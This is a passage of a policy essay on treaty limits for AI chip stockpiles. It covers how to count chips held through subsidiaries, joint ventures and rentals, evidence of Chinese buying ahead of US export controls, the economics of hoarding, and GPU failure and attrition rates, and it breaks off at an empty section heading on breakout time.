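The spectrum cap lasted less than ten years. In 1996 the commission introduced a four-part test for waiving the 20% standard (FCC, 1999). In November 2001 it voted 3 to 1 to raise the cap to 55 megahertz and then abolish it in 2003. *FCC Gets Rid of Limits on Mobile Airwaves* (Los Angeles Times, 2001) called the vote a victory for Cingular, AT&T Wireless and other large carriers. Cingular bought AT&T Wireless in 2004. The companies closest to a chip ceiling would have the same reason to lobby against it, and much more money to spend on lobbying.

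### Control through votes, contracts and options

Under European merger law, a company controls another if its rights, contracts or any other means let it exercise "decisive influence", whether or not it does so. The law sets no ownership percentage for control. A minority shareholder usually shares control if it can veto the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers, and usually doesn't if it has no such veto. A long lease of a whole business can also give control without any shares.

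This test catches a 49% owner who controls the company, but it misses some large stakes. Ryanair acquired almost 30% of its rival Aer Lingus, and the European Commission blocked a full takeover in 2007. The commission concluded that it could not make Ryanair sell the stake, because the stake did not give Ryanair decisive influence. British regulators, who apply a lower standard of "material influence", ordered Ryanair in 2013 to cut the stake to 5%.

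Canon used a structure similar to a financing vehicle when it bought Toshiba's medical equipment business in 2016. An interim company paid €800 for 95% of the shares, while Canon paid €5.28 billion for the other 5% and an option to acquire the rest. The European Commission treated the two steps as one purchase, and in 2019 it fined Canon €28 million for starting it before getting approval. Under a chip rule based on share ownership, 95% of the business would have counted as the interim company's, although Canon had paid almost the entire price. Options and buy-back rights should therefore count as ownership from the day a company acquires them.

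The CFTC also requires a trader to count its share of accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies", however small that share is, according to Willkie's *CFTC Finalizes Position Aggregation Rules* (2016). The equivalent rule for chips would count together all chips that work on the same job, whoever owns them. Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing, and a limit on holdings is supposed to make that unnecessary.

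### One company with 600,000 H100-equivalents

Suppose a company has access to 600,000 H100-equivalents. It owns 200,000 directly. A subsidiary in which it holds a 60% stake owns 150,000, and a joint venture in which it holds 40% owns 100,000. It rents the remaining 150,000 from a cloud provider on a three-year contract. The company uses 40% of the joint venture's chips and all of the others. It can also veto the joint venture's budget.

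| Chips (thousands) | Total | Owned at 50% or more | Owned at 20% or more | Ownership pro rata | Control, including vetoes | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Subsidiary (60%) | 150 | 150 | 150 | 90 | 150 | 150 |
| Joint venture (40%) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Cloud contract | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Counted | 600 | 350 | 450 | 330 | 450 | 540 |

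With a ceiling of 400,000 chips, the company could add 50,000 under the 50% test but would have to give up 140,000 under the use test. If related companies were counted separately, it would count as holding only 200,000.

The totals are easy to change on paper. If the company sold 11% of the subsidiary to a friendly investor, its stake would fall to 49% and its count under the 50% test would drop from 350,000 chips to 200,000. Its count under the control test would stay at 450,000 as long as it kept the right to run the subsidiary. Giving up its veto in the joint venture would lower that count to 350,000, but the company would also have less say over the venture's chips.

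### The costs of counting strictly

A strict rule counts some chips twice. If the joint venture's other partner owns 60%, both partners count all 100,000 chips under the 20% test. This does little harm when each company has a separate ceiling, but a national total made by adding up company totals would be 100,000 chips too high.

Counting pro rata removes the overlap. The CFTC's preliminary view was that this would be burdensome, because share buybacks and mergers keep changing the percentages. It also thought a large shareholder might influence all of a company's trades. Supporters replied that pro rata counting would reflect traders' real positions more accurately.

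The administrative objection is weaker for chips, since a monthly count would be enough and stakes in joint ventures rarely change. The objection about influence is stronger, because a parent could sell 40% of a subsidiary to passive investors, keep full control and count only 60% of the subsidiary's chips. It would be safer to count controlled companies in full and apply pro rata counting only to the rest. The company in the example would then be counted as having 450,000 chips, or 390,000 if it had no veto.

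Rented chips are harder to fit under a single ceiling. If they count only toward the renter's limit, a cloud provider could own any number as long as it had customers, and could take them all back if the agreement collapsed. If they count only toward the provider's limit, a developer could rent any number. Two ceilings would solve this, one on the chips a company owns or controls and one on the chips it can use. A rented chip would count once under each ceiling, and nobody would add the two totals together.

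A ceiling on use would require cloud providers to know who their customers are and who owns them. A provider with thousands of small customers could spend more on these checks than some of the customers spend on chips. Exporters would face a similar duty if the affiliates rule came back into force. BIS expected the rule's main change to produce only 170 extra licence applications a year, but exporters could be liable even for honest mistakes.

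Counting only long reservations would exempt most renters, but the cut-off would have to be much shorter than a year. At half of peak speed, the 150,000 rented H100-equivalents in the example could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in 78 days. If the rule exempted rentals of up to 10,000 H100-equivalents for up to 30 days, the largest exempt run would use about 1.3×10^25 FLOP, which is a fortieth of Grok 4's total but still 13 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. The rule would also have to add up renewals and contracts signed by related companies. Otherwise, a customer could avoid being counted by renting 10,000 chips through each of twenty related companies.

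Aggregation also applies across borders, so an American parent company might have to report chips owned by its Japanese subsidiary, even if Japanese law protected the information. The CFTC exempts owners from aggregation if sharing the necessary information would break the law. In a chip treaty, that exemption would give governments a reason to pass secrecy laws to shelter their companies' subsidiaries. Local inspectors could instead report the number of chips to the treaty's technical body without giving the parent any details.

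Some burdens are easier to reduce. The CFTC suggests that a parent with three subsidiaries could give each 30% of the limit and keep 10% in reserve to absorb small overruns. It also gives a new owner 60 days after an acquisition to file its notice. It refused to exempt "transitory" ownership because defining it would be more complicated than filing the notice. Lenders that seize chips from a bankrupt borrower would need a similar period to file, and longer to sell the chips.

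### Where the comparisons may not hold

The FCC issued the spectrum licences itself, so it knew the total and who held each one. Brokers report large futures positions to the CFTC. A chip regulator would start without such records or reports, and it can't attribute a chip to a parent company without knowing that the chip exists.

Mistakes are also easier to correct in these markets. A trader who exceeds a wheat limit can sell the extra contracts within minutes, and the usual harm is a distorted price. A company that exceeded a chip ceiling for three months could finish a training run in that time, and nobody could undo it. This is a reason to check claims of independence before they take effect, as Levin wanted, but nobody knows how long such checks would take for companies that add chips every week.

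State ownership could make a percentage test unworkable. The Chinese state is the majority owner of many large companies, so a strict 50% rule might count them all as one holder with one ceiling. When the European Commission reviewed a nuclear venture between France's EDF and China's CGN in 2016, it added CGN's turnover to that of other Chinese state-owned energy companies. China would presumably object to the same treatment for chips. If the treaty instead accepted each state company as independent, the Chinese government could create as many holders as it needed.

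## Evidence of buying ahead of restrictions

A company that expects a limit on its chips can buy as many as possible before the limit takes effect. Nobody has yet faced a stockpile limit, so the closest evidence is what Chinese companies did when they expected the United States to stop selling them chips. An export ban gives buyers a particularly strong reason to stock up, because they can keep the chips they already have.

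### Chinese orders before the 2022 and 2023 controls

The evidence for 2022 is thin. In August the US government told Nvidia to stop selling its two best AI chips to China, with immediate effect, and wider controls followed in October. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance Has Gobbled Up $1 Billion of Nvidia GPUs for AI* (2023) relays a Chinese report that ByteDance's orders for 2023 included A100s ordered before the August ban. The article gives no number for these A100s, and ByteDance may have needed them anyway.

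There is more evidence for 2023. In August, Malay Mail (2023) carried a Reuters summary of a Financial Times story that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for that year, worth $1 billion, and another $4 billion of GPUs for 2024. The A800 was a version of the A100 with slower links, which Nvidia made to comply with the 2022 controls. Data Center Dynamics (2023) connected the orders with fears that the United States would ban the A800 too, as it did in October. But Nvidia said that internet firms spend billions on data centres every year and often order many months ahead, according to Qian (2023) in *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*.

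Nvidia's sales figures fit ordinary demand better than buying ahead of restrictions. According to TMTPost, China and the other places affected by the October 2023 controls had provided a steady 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for several quarters. Nvidia (2023) reported total data-centre revenue of $14.5 billion in the quarter to October, up 279% in a year. Sales to the restricted places were therefore growing very fast, but so were sales elsewhere. Their share of that quarter's revenue would be $2.9 billion to $3.6 billion, so the $5 billion of orders amounted to only four or five months of normal buying.

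A steady share doesn't rule out hoarding, because Nvidia was short of chips and had to ration them. Some companies did build up stocks, and ABC 17 News' *Tencent says it stockpiled Nvidia chips but seeks Chinese replacements* reported one case in November 2023. Nvidia warned that sales to the restricted places would fall sharply (Fortune, 2023), and by February 2024 China's share of its data-centre revenue was down to about 5% (Fortune, 2024). The ban would have caused most of that fall whether or not buyers had stockpiled chips.

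### The rush for H20s in 2025

The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 controls, is a clearer case. Fortune (2025) cites analysts' estimates that Nvidia shipped about 1 million of them in 2024 for around $12 billion. In the first three months of 2025, Chinese companies ordered at least another $16 billion worth ahead of a possible ban, according to The Information. A Nikkei Asia story carried by KrASIA says ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had been preparing since 2024. They asked for about 1 million H20s, roughly a year's supply, and wanted them by the end of May if possible.

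On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export H20s to China. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of them that quarter, which began in late January (Nvidia, 2025). It could not ship another $2.5 billion that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the next. These total about $15.1 billion, so the report of $16 billion in orders is believable.

Comparing H20 sales with Nvidia's overall growth gives an estimate of how much of this was anticipation. H20 sales averaged $3 billion a quarter in 2024, and Nvidia's total revenue in early 2025 was about 35% above its average for the previous four quarters. If H20 sales had grown at the same rate, they would have been about $4.1 billion for the whole quarter, or $3.3 billion by 9 April. Buyers received $4.6 billion worth, about $1.3 billion more. At $12,000 each, that is roughly 110,000 extra H20s.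 Their combined rated speed is only that of about 16,000 H100s, although their memory makes them more useful for running models than that comparison suggests.

Even this extra amount may have another cause. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular low-cost model in January 2025, which drove a surge in H20 orders, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. Sales figures can't separate the two causes, though asking for a year's supply by May looks more like fear of a ban. Buyers clearly tried to stock up, but they had limited success. Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) reports that China's share of data-centre revenue was lower than in the previous quarter.

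### Memory and chipmaking tools

Chinese companies also bought high-bandwidth memory for making their own AI chips. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling it before expected American controls, which came in December. China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei had accumulated 13 million stacks before the controls, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. At about 0.8 H100-equivalents each, those chips would provide more computing power than Epoch AI estimates all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. A treaty that counted only finished chips would not cover stockpiled memory.

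The figures for chipmaking tools look more dramatic but are harder to interpret. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 24% in the second and 46% in the third, according to the company's quarterly results. The Dutch government had announced on 30 June that some of these machines would need an export licence from 1 September. ASML said it was delivering machines that Chinese customers had ordered in 2022 or earlier, when it could fill less than half of their demand, and that other customers had postponed theirs. Companies that ordered in 2022 can't have been reacting to a rule announced in June 2023, though they may have expected a similar one.

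### Scarce supply and the missing H200 orders

Orders can greatly overstate how much buyers will stockpile. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reports that Chinese customers had ordered more than 6 million RTX PRO 5500s, a workstation card that Nvidia can still export. One source said Nvidia expected to make no more than 3 million worldwide in 2027, and another said its partners might receive 5% to 10% of what they requested. Buyers who expect to receive so little of their orders have a good reason to request far more than they need.

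Buyers also wait when they expect the rules to loosen. Major Chinese companies showed little interest in a similar card, the RTX 6000D, in 2025, partly because they hoped the United States would allow better chips. The card's price in China has since doubled.

The H200 may be evidence against a rush, although early reports described heavy demand. After Trump agreed in December 2025 to let China buy the chip, ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA* relayed a Reuters report that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that Nvidia planned to send 40,000 to 80,000 by then. But AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that a US official told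 Congress in July 2026 that exports so far had been "minimal". On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, and said he thought China wanted to build its own chips instead.

Chinese companies want Nvidia's H200 chips, though their government may not. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that firms with American approval to buy up to 75,000 chips each held back after guidance from Beijing. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Sellers on the mainland were asking about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier.

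It isn't clear who owns the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them. That would pay for about 89,000 H200s at the $27,000 each that ServerNews reports. The rest may still belong to Nvidia or its distributors, so it would be a mistake to treat all 600,000 as a Chinese stockpile.

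### Gun sales after Sandy Hook

Firearm sales in the United States are easier to measure. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, President Obama called for a ban on assault weapons and for wider background checks on buyers. The FBI recorded 2.8 million checks that month, compared with 1.9 million in December 2011. In a 2017 study in *Science*, the economists Phillip Levine and Robin McKnight used the jump in checks to estimate that Americans bought about 3 million more guns than normal in the five months to April 2013, when the Senate rejected both measures.

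The estimate is approximate, because some sales need no check and one check can cover several guns. Some buyers may also have feared crime more than a ban. Even so, 3 million is about 15% of the checks in all of 2012, and the ban never passed. Talks on a chip limit could likewise increase orders and then fail. Because factories are already at full capacity, a rush would at first mostly raise prices and change who got the chips. If it lasted long enough for manufacturers to expand, the world could end up with more chips than if nobody had proposed a limit.

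### When buying early pays

A buyer that cares only about money should buy an extra chip early if:

*p × V > C*

Here *p* is the chance that a limit takes effect. *V* is how much more the chip would be worth to the buyer with a limit than without one. *C* is the cost of buying the chip early and holding it, including interest and the value the chip loses in the meantime.

Suppose a company buys an H200 for $27,000 one year before a possible freeze and leaves it unused. If interest is 10% and the chip loses 30% of its value over the year, the cost of holding it, *C*, is $2,700 + $8,100 = $10,800. Without a freeze, the chip is then worth $18,900. If a freeze would make it worth $54,000, twice its original price, the gain from the freeze, *V*, is $54,000 − $18,900 = $35,100. Buying early pays if the chance of a freeze is above 10,800 ÷ 35,100, or about 31%.

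The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. The interest rate and chip values are illustrative. In the cases with a 40% cut, the baseline includes the new chip, so the company can keep 60% of the extra capacity.

| Limit and terms | Chip's worth under the limit | Chance of a limit needed |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze, replacements allowed | $54,000 | 31% |
| The same, but chips lose 50% a year | $54,000 | 40% |
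| No replacements, and chips lose 50% a year | $38,600 | 65% |
| 40% cut, no compensation | $32,400 | 80% |
| 40% cut, purchase price refunded | $43,200 | 44% |
| Past reference date, no compensation | $0 | Never pays |
| Past reference date, purchase price refunded | $27,000 | Never pays |

Chips become obsolete quickly, which discourages hoarding, but much less if holders may replace old chips, because an early purchase then secures a permanent allowance. Compensation makes hoarding more attractive, because buyers get their money back for chips they have to give up. Governments could avoid this by paying only for chips bought before talks began.

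Most large AI companies would use the chip rather than store it. If it earned more than $10,800 in its first year after running costs, buying early would cost them nothing, and they should do it however unlikely a limit was. But the supply of chips, electricity and money constrains their buying, so the threat of a limit may change it less than the formula suggests.

States are harder to predict. If a government thought an extra chip would be worth $270,000 to it under a freeze, perhaps for military reasons, a 4% chance of a freeze would be enough to justify buying early. But a government that is negotiating the freeze also affects that chance, and it might buy chips to strengthen its position or hold back to keep the talks going. The Soviet Union moved its tanks before signing the CFE Treaty. China, by contrast, has kept H200s out even though the United States could withdraw the licences.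 Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that withdrawing them, along with strict action against smuggling and remote access, would raise American computing capacity in 2027 from six times China's to twelve times. Beijing seems willing to accept that risk for the sake of its own chip industry.

### Ways to discourage early buying

The most direct remedy is to give no credit for chips bought after a reference date that has already passed. In the table, this makes hoarding unprofitable as long as buyers don't expect an exception for chips on order. It does not deter a holder that plans to hide its chips.

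A short gap between announcement and effect also helps limit buying ahead. The H20 rule gave Nvidia no grace period, which kept $2.5 billion of chips out of China in that quarter alone. In October 2023 the American controls took effect for Nvidia weeks earlier than scheduled, while the Dutch government gave two months' notice of its rule on chipmaking tools. Sudden rules are hard on sellers, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20s and materials it could no longer use. A treaty can't be as sudden because buyers would know about the talks, but the parties could apply its limits at signing instead of waiting for ratification.

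Grain exports offer a model for reporting large orders. In 1972 the Soviet Union quietly bought a large share of the American wheat crop before officials understood how much it was taking, and prices soared. American exporters that sell 100,000 tonnes or more of a crop to one destination in a day must now tell the Department of Agriculture by the next business day. Chip designers could likewise report orders above, say, 10,000 H100-equivalents, counting orders from related companies together. They should report deliveries and cancellations too, since orders alone would exaggerate the build-up and might frighten rivals into ordering more. Other countries would have little reason to trust Huawei's reports unless they could check them.

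A standstill would halt chip deliveries, or hold them to an agreed rate, while governments negotiate. Without one, the world's stock would quadruple during eighteen months of talks if it kept growing at its recent rate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed an informal halt to nuclear tests during their test-ban talks, from late 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Each could detect most of the others' tests from a distance, but governments can't detect most chip deliveries that way. A complete halt would also cost Nvidia alone more than $1 billion a day in revenue, and China would object to stopping while so far behind. The parties might more easily accept a standstill for the few weeks between agreeing on a text and applying it, because they would already have settled how many chips each could keep.

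## How fast an AI chip stock shrinks with age

If a limit stopped new chips from arriving, the existing stock would shrink as old ones dropped out of service. A chip's life can end in three ways. It can fail in a way that no reset or repair can fix. Its owner can switch it off while it still works, because a newer chip does the same job with less electricity. Or it can reach the end of its accounting lifespan, which affects its owner's reported profits but not whether the chip works. Estimates of how long AI chips last range from one year to at least eight, partly because people confuse these three endings.

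### Where the 9% figure comes from

The best-known failure rate for AI chips, 9% a year, comes from Meta's training run for its Llama 3 405B model in 2024. Meta used 16,384 H100s and published the causes of interruptions during 54 days of the run. According to Lockwood's notes on hardware reliability, there were 466 interruptions, 47 of them planned. Meta attributed 148 of the other 419 to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory.

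Those 220 interruptions equal 1.34% of the chips in 54 days, or about 9% in a year. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed that figure along with one of 27% over three years, which is just 9% times three. (Compounding gives 25%.)

But an interruption doesn't necessarily mean a chip failed permanently. The GPU category includes failures of NVLink, the fast connection between chips, and the totals don't show how many of the 220 chips worked again after a reset. The 9% is therefore closer to an upper bound on Meta's permanent losses than to an estimate of them.

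*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) counted errors and replacements separately on Delta, a research supercomputer at the University of Illinois with both H100s and previous-generation A100s.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 448 | 608 |
| Days observed | 895 | 146 |
| Critical errors | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| Chips replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Replaced per year | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The last row divides the share of chips replaced by the number of years observed. For the A100s, that is 4 of 448 chips (0.89%) over 895 days (2.45 years), or 0.36% a year. Delta's staff replaced one A100 for about every 3,700 critical errors. A reset or reboot usually cleared the other errors. For example, after one serious memory error, an H100 server was out of service for 19 hours before it accepted jobs again.

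Six replacements are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The two H100 replacements in 146 days are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year. Delta's chips also ran in fairly mild conditions, with liquid cooling, average temperatures of 40°C or less, and average utilisation of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s. The count excludes the testing period before Delta opened, when errors were about ten times as frequent and staff replaced faulty hardware. Excluding it is appropriate for a stockpile limit, since most chips in an existing stock would already have survived their first months.

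The H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often per chip as the A100s. Cui and colleagues attribute this mainly to the H100's larger memory, which is 96 gigabytes compared with the A100's 40. Both chips can replace a faulty row of memory with a spare, but the H100 has no more spare rows than the A100, and eight replacements on the H100s failed. Newer chips with even more memory might fail more often unless Nvidia has added spare rows.

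In *Keeping 20k GPUs healthy*, on the discussion site Hacker News, an engineer who posts as thundergolfer says an H100 averages about 50 days between critical errors, but that only a minority of GPU failures appear to be permanent.

### Seven years of Titan

Chips as recent as the H100 haven't been in use long enough to show how they hold up after six or seven years. The best long-term record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* analyses more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation and finds that reliability depended on how well the chips shed heat.

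*SSH-Net* (2026) applies a new statistical model to the Titan records. Its cleaned data cover 19,319 GPUs, of which 4,220 (22%) failed at least once over nearly seven years. The first failure was "falling off the bus" (the computer lost contact with the GPU) for 1,127 of them and a memory error that the hardware could not correct for the other 3,093. Dividing the 4,220 failures by 100,000 GPU-years gives roughly 4% a year. This is only a rough guide to permanent losses, because the failure count and the GPU-years come from analyses that don't cover exactly the same chips, and a chip may still work after its first failure.

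Loss rates also varied widely around the average, even for the same model of chip in the same machine. Titan's fans blew cold air in from the bottom of each cabinet, so the lowest of the three cages was the coolest. Goedecke reports in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that over 95% of the GPUs in that cage survived three years. After six years, more than 90% had survived in the cage's best positions and a little over 60% in its worst, which implies losses of about 1.7% and 8% a year.

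Goedecke also traced a popular claim that AI chips last "three years at most", which Tom's Hardware reported in 2024, to an anonymous Google architect. The architect apparently made it in an interview with a company that pays insiders by the hour. Goedecke counters with Google's statement that some of its TPUs were still running at full load after eight years, and with a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired an A100 server. Neither company published failure counts, and Amazon could have replaced many chips inside those servers. But a three-year maximum is hard to reconcile with either statement, or with the evidence from Titan.

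### Retiring chips that still work

Oak Ridge shut down its Titan supercomputer because its successor, Summit, was a better use of money and staff, not because Titan had worn out. The same logic applies to AI chips when electricity is scarce. By Goedecke's figures, Nvidia's B100 does five times the work of an A100 for twice the power, so an owner with a fixed power supply could do 2.5 times as much work by replacing every A100 with B100s.

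A shortage of chips weakens that logic. In October 2026 Mark Zuckerberg said that even an H100 was worth more than a year earlier, and that Meta would probably keep using GPUs after writing off their cost. In *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, Feeley (2026) takes this as a sign that AI chips behave more like buildings than like perishable goods. That may be going too far, since a glut could reverse the price increase within months. But a stockpile limit would keep chips scarce for as long as it lasted.

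Some draft treaties restrict sales of chips less than sales of chipmaking machines. The notes to one of them, on the If Anyone Builds It website, give an AI chip's life as "typically only a few years". That is a fair description when owners can buy better chips. Under a treaty that made better chips hard to get, owners would keep their old ones for longer, so the effects of a permissive sales policy would last longer than that estimate implies.

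### Lifetimes in company accounts

When a company buys a server, it spreads the cost over the server's "useful life" instead of counting it all in one year. The large cloud companies have mostly lengthened this period, according to theCUBE Research for the first three companies in the table and Fortune (2025) for Meta.

| Company | Earlier useful life of servers | Useful life in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
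| Amazon | 3 years in 2017, rising to 6 in 2024 | 6 years, but 5 for some equipment |
| Alphabet | 4 years until 2022 | 6 years |
| Microsoft | 4 years until 2022 | 6 years |
| Meta | 4 to 5 years until 2024 | 5.5 years for most |

The investor Michael Burry, who bet against the American housing market before 2008, attacked these depreciation periods as too long in late 2025. He called the practice a common fraud and estimated that it would understate the industry's depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Burry thinks two to three years is realistic, while Nvidia replied that its customers use four to six years based on experience, according to National Law Review.

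Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the estimates are unreasonable. Under accounting rules, a useful life is the time a company itself expects to use an asset, so two companies can properly give the same chip different lives. Amazon and Meta changed their estimates in opposite directions in the same reporting season. Amazon also took about $920 million in charges on equipment it retired early, which suggests that unrealistic lives eventually show up in financial results.

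The argument was still going on in November 2026, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said software could keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal (2026) replies in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a chip can be economically obsolete while it still runs, so working chips don't prove that the accounts are right.

An obsolete chip can still run, which also matters for a stockpile limit. Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom* reports that Meta's change to a 5.5-year accounting life added $2.6 billion to its 2025 earnings of $60.5 billion. The change did not make any chip last longer. If a company writes off 100,000 chips over five years, it will then have none left on its books, but if 1% fail each year, it will still have about 95,000 in its data centres. Negotiators might use book value to work out compensation, but they should not let holders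 drop chips from a declaration just because the chips are fully written off.

### The survival formula

If a stock loses the same share of its chips every year and nobody adds any, its size is:

*stock after t years = starting stock × (1 − attrition rate)^t*

At 9%, for example, 0.91 multiplied by itself five times is 0.62, so 62% of the chips remain after five years.

| Attrition rate | Left after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Time to halve |
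|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 69 years |
| 3% | 97% | 86% | 74% | 23 years |
| 9% | 91% | 62% | 39% | 7 years |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% | 3 years |

The 1% row is close to Delta's replacement rate. A rate of 3% is near the top of the plausible range for Delta's H100s and a little below the rough average for Titan. Meta's run would have had a rate of 9% only if every GPU interruption had permanently disabled a chip. Permanent failures alone don't come near 20% in any of these fleets, so a stock would shrink that fast only if owners also retired working chips.

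Real failure rates change as chips age. Engineers expect many failures at first, then a long period at a steady rate, and then a rise as parts wear out. Cui and colleagues saw the early drop at Delta and no clear trend in the error rate afterwards, but they observed the A100s for less than two and a half years. The H100 came out in 2022, so the ten-year column is a guess for any chip of that generation.

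### What owners would do to keep chips alive

The failure data come from fleets whose owners could buy replacements, and Meta's fleet was running one of the largest training jobs of its time. Owners would treat their chips differently if they could no longer buy more.

They would repair more. Cui and colleagues note that a chip which has stopped communicating with its host computer often has only a loose connection, or contacts damaged by repeated heating and cooling. A technician can fix some of these faults. Titan's operators put its GPUs through three rounds of rework, two on the mechanical assembly and one on the circuit boards. Faulty high-bandwidth memory is harder to repair because it sits in the same package as the processor.

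Owners would also strip broken servers for parts. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers with eight chips each. In 200 of them one chip has failed, and in another 25 the mainboard has failed but the chips still work. That leaves 775 complete servers. If the company uses the 200 good chips from the 25 servers with failed mainboards to replace the 200 failed chips, it has 975 complete servers.

Tom's Hardware reported that using a GPU less also prolongs its life, though cloud companies rarely do this because an idle chip earns nothing. A government that kept chips mainly as a reserve would not mind using them little from day to day. Its stock would then last longer, which would undermine the purpose of a limit.

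Owners may also be able to tell which servers are most likely to fail and give them lighter work or better cooling. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Predict, Prioritize*, ranked the servers in a commercial cluster with thousands of GPUs by their risk of failure. The 5% that they ranked highest had 64% of later failures, although they could not predict when a chip would fail.

Other factors would make the stock shrink faster. Servers also need fans, power supplies, network equipment and software updates, and a chip maker with few new sales might stop supporting old products. If a treaty let owners buy everything except the chips, I expect these factors would have a modest effect. Losses of 1% to 3% a year seem more likely than 9% for the first five years of a freeze, but this is an extrapolation, because no one has run a frozen stock of AI chips.

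### Three rules for replacing dead chips

A treaty could forbid replacements, allow one new chip for each failed one, or allow new chips with the same total performance as the failed ones. The table shows what a holder of 100,000 H100s would have after five years under each rule if every replacement were a B200, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100.

| Rule | H100-equivalents at 3% attrition | At 9% | At 20% |
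|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 86,000 | 62,000 | 33,000 |
| Chip for chip | 118,000 | 148,000 | 186,000 |
| Equal performance | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Under the chip-for-chip rule, a holder gains capacity faster if more of its chips break, so it has an incentive to run them hot or to report working ones as dead. Minimum ages for replacement, like those for battleships, would slow the gain but leave the incentive. Limiting replacements to the performance lost would remove the incentive, at least for speed, but memory would still need its own limit. If the holder replaced its dead H100s with H200s, total memory would rise by 29% in five years at 9% annual attrition.

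Forbidding replacements is the only one of these rules under which the stock shrinks with age, and it would be the hardest on honest users. A hospital whose server died would have to rent capacity or go without. A complete ban on making AI chips would have the same effect worldwide, but the If Anyone Builds It notes discuss it only as a fallback if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible.

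If factories may replace lost chips, someone has to decide how many have been lost. For a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, replacing 1% a year takes 200,000 and replacing 9% takes 1.8 million. If the parties allowed 9% replacement while only 1% of chips were failing, the stock would grow by 1.6 million in the first year. It would be safer to release each new chip only after an old one has been certified as destroyed.

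### Fewer chips and better algorithms

Better algorithms can make even a shrinking stock more useful. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues report, a stock that loses 9% of its chips a year and gets no new ones would still have about 2.7 times as much useful capacity each year as the year before (3 × 0.91).

The factor of three is very uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% range from 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3.

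| Efficiency gain per year | Net change at 3% attrition | At 9% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8× | 1.7× | 1.6× | 1.4× |
| 3× | 2.9× | 2.7× | 2.4× |
| 5.3× | 5.1× | 4.8× | 4.2× |

Attrition makes little difference to any of the estimates in the table. With attrition of 9% a year, the gain over five years is still about 12 times on the lowest estimate, about 150 times on the middle one and about 2,600 times on the highest. Attrition at that rate would cancel out the gains from better algorithms only if algorithmic efficiency improved by about 10% a year or less.

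Algorithmic progress could slow a great deal under a limit. Researchers test new ideas on chips, and the estimates come from years when their chip supply was growing. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the measured gain appears only in large training runs and that small models have improved far more slowly. A holder with a small stock might therefore gain less than the table suggests. The Scher draft's ban on some AI research would slow progress further if inspectors could enforce it, but algorithms are much easier to hide than data centres.

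Scher and colleagues point out that some models close to the frontier in 2025 used only a few times the 10^24 FLOP at which their ban begins. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three a year, a run just under the limit could produce an equally capable model within a year and a half.

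Governments that wanted to hold useful capacity steady would have to remove working chips as well as wait for others to fail. Starting from 20 million H100-equivalents, 9% attrition would leave 18.2 million after a year. Offsetting a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency would require cutting the stock to 6.7 million, so governments would have to destroy 11.5 million H100-equivalents of working chips. At the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress, they would still have to destroy about 7 million.

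## Calculating breakout time and the effect of hidden chips

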